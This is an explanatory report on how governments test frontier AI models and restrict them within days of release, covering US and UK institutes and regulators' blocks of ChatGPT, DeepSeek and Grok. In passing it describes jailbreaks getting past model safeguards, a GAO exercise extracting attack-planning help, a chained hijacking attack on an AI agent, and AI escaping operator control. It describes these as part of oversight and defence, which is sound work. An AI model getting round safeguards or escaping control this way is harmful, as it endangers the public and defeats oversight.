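# Government monitoring of frontier AI launches and the capacity to intervene within days of release

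## Monitoring, evaluation and intervention around a model release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments test some of these models before public release, and several also have legal powers to restrict a model afterward. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does much of this testing. By 8 November 2026, when PBS News published *AP sources* (2026), the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

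Testing and legal powers both affect who in government would know if someone demonstrated a serious flaw in a new flagship model the day after its launch, and what they could do that week. This became a practical question in June 2026, when a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launch. A rapid intervention is an act of this kind, which changes who may use a model or on what terms within days of a release or a reported problem.

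A model that passes testing before release may still prove dangerous afterwards. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give two reasons in *Deployment Corrections*, a paper on how developers should respond to incidents. Testers miss things, partly because some dangers arise only when a model interacts with real users, including hostile ones, and with other software. And a model that was safe enough at launch can become more capable when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats some frontier AI incidents as to be expected, even with safeguards in place.

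### How a model reaches its users, and how a developer withdraws it

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Many frontier developers keep the weights on servers that they or a partner control, and sell access to the model. The public uses the model through the developer's app. Companies build it into their own products through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Cloud companies resell the same access to their customers. Fable 5 was available in all of these ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the chat site Claude.ai, two other products, the company's developer platform, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

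On every one of these routes, the model runs on machines operated by the developer or a reseller, and the operator can shut off access. Users hold no copy that would need to be recalled. (A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control, because anyone can then run a copy.) A withdrawal has to cover every route, and each may need to be shut off separately. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it named a day for its own services but promised access through the three clouds only "as quickly as possible".

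Switching a model off is the most drastic of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues describe. A developer can start by blocking particular users or serving only an approved list of them. It can also limit how many requests each customer may send per hour, filter certain kinds of answer, cut the model's access to outside tools, or forbid its use in high-stakes settings. Companies have removed models quickly before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues warn that these are weak precedents for a flagship model today, because neither had been up long enough for other businesses to depend on it. A sudden shutdown can itself cause harm if a hospital or a power company has built the model into its work.

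### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

The flaw will often be a failure of safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones, and a developer can choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5 to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would get through only if it looked very innocent.

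A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that the developer had blocked as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic has an interest in seeing jailbreaks of its own product classified as minor, but the distinction is useful whoever applies it. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, officials can learn very little from the mere fact that someone has jailbroken a new model, and a government that acted on every such report would be intervening constantly.

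Government testers examine both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and the two kinds of result are easy to confuse. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, said in its May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Tests on these versions measure what the model can do, which indicates the damage that could follow if every protection failed. They don't measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to reach those capabilities.

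The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, did the opposite in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly tested the released products ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with the safeguards on. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators met resistance from all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but still got usable information for planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results should not be used to rank the platforms. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The exercise is therefore good evidence that determined people can get past the safeguards of released products, but much weaker evidence of how much the models helped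 them beyond what they could have found elsewhere.

An official who receives a new jailbreak report needs results from tests of the model without safeguards, which show what it can do, and from tests of the released product, which show whether the jailbreak gets past the safeguards. A model with alarming abilities may be acceptable on the market if its safeguards hold. A broken safeguard may also matter little if any older model would have given the same answer.

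### Notification, evaluation and restriction

Around a launch, governments may receive notice that a model is coming or that a problem has appeared (notification), test the model using their own staff or a contractor (evaluation), and limit or stop its use (restriction). These are separate capacities, and many authorities have only one of them.

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain large models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified two gaps in the requirement. Developers did not have to report a dangerous capability they noticed outside a formal safety test, and even those with a duty to report might not have had to do anything else.

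CAISI evaluates models but does not restrict them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers that also cover testing after release. NIST describes the results as shared information and voluntary improvements. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), extended this voluntary approach. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. *Controlling Advanced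 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

A government can also restrict a model without evaluating it. An export-control office or a data-protection regulator may have the power to stop a service but no staff who can test it. The Congressional Research Service treats the June suspension as a separate approach from the voluntary review, and legally it was, because the power to act came from outside the testing arrangements.

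The split can slow a response because the people who know about a danger tend to work separately from the people who can act on it. Wasil and colleagues describe how a warning can fail to prompt action. A junior official may receive it and not know whom to tell, or may tell a senior official who lacks the background to understand the danger.

### The five steps of a response

The time a government needs to restrict a model is the sum of five durations. Detection lasts from the first demonstration of a flaw until a responsible official knows of it. Verification lasts until testers have confirmed the flaw and judged how serious it is. The other three are the time it takes for somebody with authority to decide, for lawyers to issue a valid order, and for the developer to comply.

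In a hypothetical case, a company launches a flagship model on a Tuesday. At nine on Wednesday morning, a university researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed help with attacks on water utilities. Everyone involved works through the weekend.

| Step | What happens in the invented case | Time | What a government could have arranged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The researcher writes to a general government address, and a duty officer finds the right office | 6 hours | A known contact point whose staff recognise a serious report |
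| Verification | Testers obtain access, reproduce the jailbreak and compare the answers with those of older models | 72 hours | Access to the model and its safeguards, baseline results, trained staff |
| Decision | Three departments agree that the flaw is grave enough to act on | 12 hours | An agreed severity threshold and one named decision-maker |
| Order | Lawyers pick a legal power, draft the order and serve it | 24 hours | A legal instrument, drafted and checked |
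| Compliance | The developer closes its app and API, and the cloud resellers follow | 6 hours | A contact at the developer who answers at any hour |

The steps take 120 hours in total, and the model is shut down at nine on Monday morning. Verification takes 72 of those hours. Halving the time for every other step would save one day. If testers already had access and earlier results to compare with, the government could instead cut verification to 12 hours, and the order would take effect at nine on Friday evening. Legal drafting would then be the longest step, at 24 hours. Using a ready-made instrument that takes four hours to complete would bring the shutdown forward to one o'clock on Friday morning.

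Some steps can overlap. Lawyers can draft while testers test, which in the original case would save a day. But the total can't be shorter than the slowest step, so speeding up the others soon stops saving time. If the government has no power that fits the case, the fourth step never finishes, and intervention depends on whether the developer agrees to act on request.

An official in a hurry can also skip verification. In this example, that shortens the response by three days but shifts the risk to the model's users, who may lose a service over a flaw that turns out to be trivial.

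### What a government can prepare before the launch

Pre-positioning means arranging access, staff, legal instruments and contacts before a release. The best available attempt to measure how much depends on it is small. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated whether a government could use a given capability in time across a range of imagined AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that it could not unless it had actively prepared. Cyber and biological crises were rated somewhat better, because existing institutions could improvise part of the response. The researchers did the ratings themselves and covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, so the ratings illustrate the method more than they establish the result, although the direction of the result is unsurprising.

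To detect AI emergencies, Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with staff who can recognise them, and auditors who work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors in nuclear plants. They reason that the developer's own employees will often notice a problem first. An inspector in the building could also hear of a problem before anyone has written a report.

Verification is faster when testers already have tests that the model cannot have seen in training. CAISI helped produce one such test, DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI built the set of 600 chemistry questions about work that could be used for good or harm, and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. With those scores, a tester can tell within hours whether a new model's answers go beyond those of its predecessors. The scores don't help with cybersecurity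 flaws, which need a separate baseline.

The decision to intervene is harder to prepare, because people must agree in advance on how serious a problem has to be to justify it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. Such a standard would bind Anthropic and the other companies that helped draft the proposal, so a government may want to set a different threshold, but it does need to set one. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over thresholds, or over whether events have crossed them, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations.

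A legal order has to fit the controls the developer actually has. Officials who know beforehand that a company can restrict certain users or functions can ask for that, rather than issue an order the company can carry out only by cutting off everyone. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to state in customer contracts that access may be suddenly restricted, and to define fallback systems for customers in safety-critical work. Both steps make it easier to comply within hours.

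None of these preparations can substitute for another. In some of the loss-of-control crises that Mengesha and colleagues examined, where an AI system escapes its operators' control, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were essential, so a single gap would make the response fail. Wasil and colleagues therefore want regular drills as well as written plans. A drill replaces the invented hours above with real ones, and it may well show that the slowest step is one nobody had suspected.

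## 2023 to 2025: voluntary testing agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom

At the start of 2023, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a government office that could test a frontier model. The first arrangement came in July 2023, when seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their systems before release. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a page where the company reports on such promises, now lists the US and UK government institutes among its outside evaluators, along with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

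In a letter of 5 October 2023, published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, Anthropic answered the British government's questions on nine areas, including model evaluations, information sharing and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) a few weeks later, around the time of the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) is part of NIST, which works on measurement and standards. It grew out of an executive order of October 2023, and Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) dates its launch to February 2024.

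By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, but its first published results came from models that anyone could already use. In June it tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and shared the results with its US counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this access was probably very shallow, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is only an inference from Anthropic's silence, but the worry behind it is sound, because testers with shallow access may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, find later.

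### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, added the one compulsory element by telling the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

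The order applied to models above a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes it a workable trigger for early notice, even though it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

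The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to keep US industry able to supply the military. It lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industrial base. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that also runs export controls, explained how this covered AI in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). BIS reasoned that arms manufacturers would build the models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models, and BIS's industrial survey covered the results of bioweapons tests for this reason. The argument is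 coherent, but it addresses public safety only indirectly, and it supported only a demand for information. The duty gave BIS no role in testing models and no power to delay their release.

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in which companies would notify it each quarter of any model above the threshold that they were developing or planned to develop within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) told clients that companies that failed to report could be forced to produce the information, criminally prosecuted, or both.

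This system would have been of little use in the week after a launch, because three months could pass before the next notification and another month before the answers arrived. It would have been more useful before a launch, because officials would have known up to six months ahead that a large model was coming. That is enough time to recruit testers and collect baseline results. But the quarterly reports never began. The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through an order that the Congressional Research Service identifies as Executive Order 14148. The rescission did not change the Defense Production Act, but it removed the instruction to use the Act on AI developers.

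### The agreements of August 2024

While the reporting duty was still in force, the US institute also obtained access to the models themselves. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would provide major new models before and after their public release. The institute would work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British partner.

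Access after release matters at least as much for rapid intervention as access before release, because testers who already have access when a jailbreak is reported can start checking it at once.

The agreements left much to the companies' discretion. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. As NIST announced them, they included no veto over a launch, no minimum testing period, no deadline for fixing problems found in testing, and no requirement to publish results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements lacked public transparency and did not include every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up only in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. Under these terms, a company could hand over a model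 shortly before launch, hear the institute's concerns, and still release it on schedule.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests on both models, and each developer received initial findings before release. The institutes published a technical report on each model, along with summaries in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

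| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Time with the model | A "limited period", number of days unpublished | A "limited period", number of days unpublished |
| US cyber test, 40 public challenges | 32.5% solved (best comparison model 35%) | 45% solved (best comparison model 35%) |
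| UK cyber test, "apprentice" level tasks | 36% solved (best comparison model 29%) | 46% solved (best comparison model 46%) |

For the cyber tests, the institutes turned each model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Software gave the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it in an isolated test environment and returned the output, and the cycle repeated. In the US test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", within 100 messages. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that a user who can easily check for success can also keep trying. Across all individual attempts, o1 succeeded 35% of the time.

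Far stronger models have since replaced both Sonnet and o1, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The tests were also coarse. Each of the 40 challenges was worth 2.5 percentage points, so Sonnet trailed the best comparison model by the equivalent of one challenge and o1 led by the equivalent of four. The institutes computed the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of scores across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For o1's score of 45%, the standard error was about eight points, nearly as much as its ten-point lead.

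In biology, results depended heavily on how the testers set up the model. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on questions about practical laboratory research, but when the US institute gave it bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. With another week, testers might have tried other tools and found more. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they expected users to discover techniques that would improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards more thoroughly.

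Staff also spent part of the limited testing period making the tests work. They first ran each model on practice tasks, looked for faults that might depress its scores, and adjusted their prompts and software. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff had to fix their setup and rerun the full set of tests. That version also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so the results were for a model similar but not identical to the one on sale. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the cyber tests, so people outside the institute were already learning to judge such results in 2024.

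The US institute tested Sonnet's built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which got past them in most cases. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could routinely get past the safeguards in the version it tested. NIST observes that this matched earlier research on other AI systems, and that a developer may have further protections outside the model. Sonnet's modest scores in biology and cyber also made the failure less alarming than it would be in a more capable model. Still, the agreements did not require any action in response to these findings. The institutes stated in both technical reports that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release.

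The findings on Sonnet became public on 19 November, four weeks after the launch. UK AISI withheld its biology results. OpenAI said in its safety report on o1 that the institutes had tested a version of the model, but it did not include their findings.

### New names and the legal status of the institutes

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, who feared that the government no longer treated bias and discrimination as a priority. His criticism concerns harms that build up across society. The institute's work on jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, which matters most around a launch, deepened that year.

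Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the change as a break with regulation and gives CAISI a role in guarding against burdensome foreign rules. Testing would continue, with CAISI signing voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and serving as industry's main point of contact in the government. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the office's core function had stayed largely the same.

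The same article notes that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing and that bills to establish it in statute had not passed. The executive order behind its creation was revoked in January 2025, but the administration chose to keep the office. A Commerce Secretary could give it a new mission by press release, and a later one could presumably close it the same way. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also depends on what UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls voluntary collaborations. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or order it to withdraw one.

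### The weaknesses found in 2025

Despite this, testing in 2025 went well beyond the institutes' work in late 2024. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI staff learn how the system was built before they attacked the released product in July. They found two security flaws that, under some conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in.

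CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, its staff combined the flaws with a method of misleading the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the staff had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have dismissed the flaws as harmless, which is a good argument for giving testers more time and for employing people who understand both ordinary software security and AI.

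From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened the defences in response. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met roughly every week. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with certain protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the account bans that would have stopped a real attacker. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI has not published how long any fixes took. It reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and says that, by the end, developing a universal attack would have triggered many warnings.

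Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment. Some attacks disguised a harmful request, and others misled the classifiers with false statements. Anthropic restructured the safeguards after one universal jailbreak because it decided that patching that single attack would not solve the problem it had exposed. Anthropic, too, gave no repair times.

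The only published interval from report to fix is one business day, which OpenAI reported about its own product. CAISI endorsed the companies' accounts in a short NIST statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which refers readers to the two blog posts for details. UK AISI did much the same. Neither institute published its own list of findings with dates. The companies chose their examples, and they were unlikely to choose a flaw that took months to repair.

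### Whether access by consent is enough

Critics of voluntary testing object that access comes late, is too brief and can end whenever the developer likes. The first two complaints apply more to 2024 than to 2025. In 2024 the institutes had a limited period with a model that was about to launch, and they wrote that more time would allow firmer conclusions. By 2025 they were testing prototype safeguards months before a release and continuing afterwards. OpenAI now argues that ongoing work is worth more than one-off tests before a launch, and so concedes much of the criticism of the earlier arrangement. The third complaint still applies, because the companies chose to give this access and no rule requires them to continue it.

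Later evidence supports the third complaint. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The reported refusal came a year after Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to work with the institutes. Neither side has said that the relationship is over.

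The main defence of consent is that it gets flaws fixed faster than an order would. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were fixed quickly. CAISI's staff had found them themselves, so they didn't need to wait for a warning or reproduce somebody else's attack. OpenAI could also act without waiting for officials to agree on a legal power. In the hypothetical water-utility jailbreak, the decision and the legal order alone took 36 hours. An order can keep people away from a flawed model, but the developer's engineers still have to fix it.

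Voluntary agreements may also give governments deeper access. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't as easily compel weekly meetings or custom test versions, and a company that expects every finding to lead to an order has a reason to share less. Still, close cooperation can exist alongside a power to intervene. Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants work every day beside plant staff, even though their agency can shut the plants down.

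The speed argument is strongest for flaws that the developer wants to fix and can fix quickly. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's own customers, and OpenAI could fix them in a day. The jailbreak that made Anthropic rebuild its safeguards is a harder case because, under a voluntary agreement, it was up to Anthropic whether customers kept access to the affected system during the rebuilding. Neither company's account mentions an institute asking it to delay or withdraw a model, so the cooperation of 2025 offers no evidence of what happens when testers want a model taken down and the developer disagrees.

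## 2023 to early 2026: regulators that blocked or pre-approved AI services

Unlike the testing institutes, which relied on consent, other regulators had legal powers to act against an unwilling company. They enforced general laws on personal data or online content, and none had a mandate for frontier AI. Between March 2023 and January 2026 they restricted ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, sometimes within days. China instead requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch.

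### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after seeing press reports, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

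The inquiry soon went beyond the bug. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it. On 30 March, ten days after the bug and 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice.

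The power came from Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a ban on processing their data is in practice a ban on the service. The Garante normally decides as a panel, but its president can act alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. Such a measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The panel ratified this one on 8 April.

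OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and had 20 days to report on its compliance. It offered a meeting on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the panel by video on 5 April. The Garante had based its order on what it could see from outside the company, and sent its first detailed questions about how ChatGPT worked on 4 April, five days after the order.

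On 11 April, the Garante set nine conditions, which it lists in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the service back:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data
- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from others
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible
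- show users the privacy notice before they registered or returned
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest
- give users an easy way to object to training on their own data
- ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away minors

The other two conditions, a plan for real age verification and a public information campaign, had deadlines in May.

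OpenAI reported on 28 April, 29 days after the original order, that it had met the first seven conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* notes that the Garante let ChatGPT return. OpenAI had not fully solved the problem of false information and told the Garante that it was still researching corrections. The age check relied on whatever age a user entered. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with producing an age verification system within weeks, but by the Garante's own account, OpenAI did not name an outside company to verify ages until 29 September.

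### The limits of Italy's power

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for privacy violations around the launch. Rome's civil court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, when a company has a single base in the EU, that country's authority leads on its cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed over its pending case, even though it had opened the case lawfully and the alleged violations predated that recognition.

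The judgment narrows what Italy could do today about a developer with a base in another EU country. It did not address whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and the 2023 block was not before the court. The court pointed to an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. A national regulator could therefore still block a service in the week after its launch, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months.

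A lead authority can also act urgently. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used these urgent powers over AI before.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

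The Chinese company DeepSeek announced its R1 models on 20 January 2025, and its app drew millions of downloads within days. The Italian consumer group Altroconsumo complained to the Garante, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January, the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to say what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China.

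DeepSeek replied almost at once, on 29 January according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), though the authority's press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the date of arrival as 30 January. DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was gone from the stores, but that people in Italy could still open the website and registered users could still log in.

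The full panel imposed a "definitive" limitation that day, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. It reasoned that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy because they could use it, whatever the company said. It also found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, published its privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and never appointed a representative in the EU. The order came ten days after the R1 announcement and two days after the Garante's first questions. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026.

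OpenAI had negotiated its return in a month, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it and remained banned. But the order was addressed to two companies in China, and removing the app from the stores did not close the service, which was still available through the website. The order also covered only those companies' processing of data, not copies of the model that other people ran from its published weights.

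South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach. It wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January and began its own analysis of the service. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The Commission expected the fixes to take a long time, so it recommended a suspension. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, 15 days after the Commission's first letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

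The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. AP (2025) cites an estimate that about 1.2 million people in South Korea were using the app on smartphones in late January, so the measure left a large group exposed to the practices that worried the Commission. Officials could only advise them to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

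On 23 April, the Commission approved its findings that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, without consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that by then DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy and let users opt out of training. But the Commission had not yet been able to confirm that the company had deleted the prompts it had transferred.

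### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of whom appeared to be women (Computer Weekly, 2026). Other reports described sexualised images of children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 (Reuters, *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026). Two days earlier, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers, but this did not satisfy the government. Malaysia followed on 11 January (BOL News, *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content*, 2026). Its communications regulator had already heard from X on 7 and 9 January. The regulator complained that X relied on users to report bad images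 and did nothing about the tool's design (Marketing-Interactive, 2026). Malaysia said it would restore access only once effective safeguards were in place.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X just as early, on 5 January, and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, according to DIGIT. But it did not open a formal investigation until 12 January, when two countries had already blocked Grok. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this and kept investigating.

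Ofcom's procedure explains most of the difference. It must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and let the company respond in full before making a final decision. It generally has to apply to a court to have a service blocked. The European Commission opened its own formal case against X over Grok on 26 January, 16 days after Indonesia's block, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Opening a case does not itself change what users can do.

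The slower procedure protects companies from a regulator's mistakes and may produce a decision that courts uphold. It also leaves people unprotected until it ends, unless the company changes its product under pressure. X did so within days, but several governments were acting at once, so nobody can tell which of them caused the change.

Even the Garante did not act as quickly here as it had before, although it had the legal power to do so. After an inquiry into deepfakes, it issued a warning to users of tools such as Grok and ChatGPT (Garante Privacy, 2026).

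### Why the blocks were fast

| Service and country | Starting event | Restriction | Days between | Form of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | Order to the company |
| DeepSeek, Italy | R1 announcement, 20 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 10 | Order to the company |
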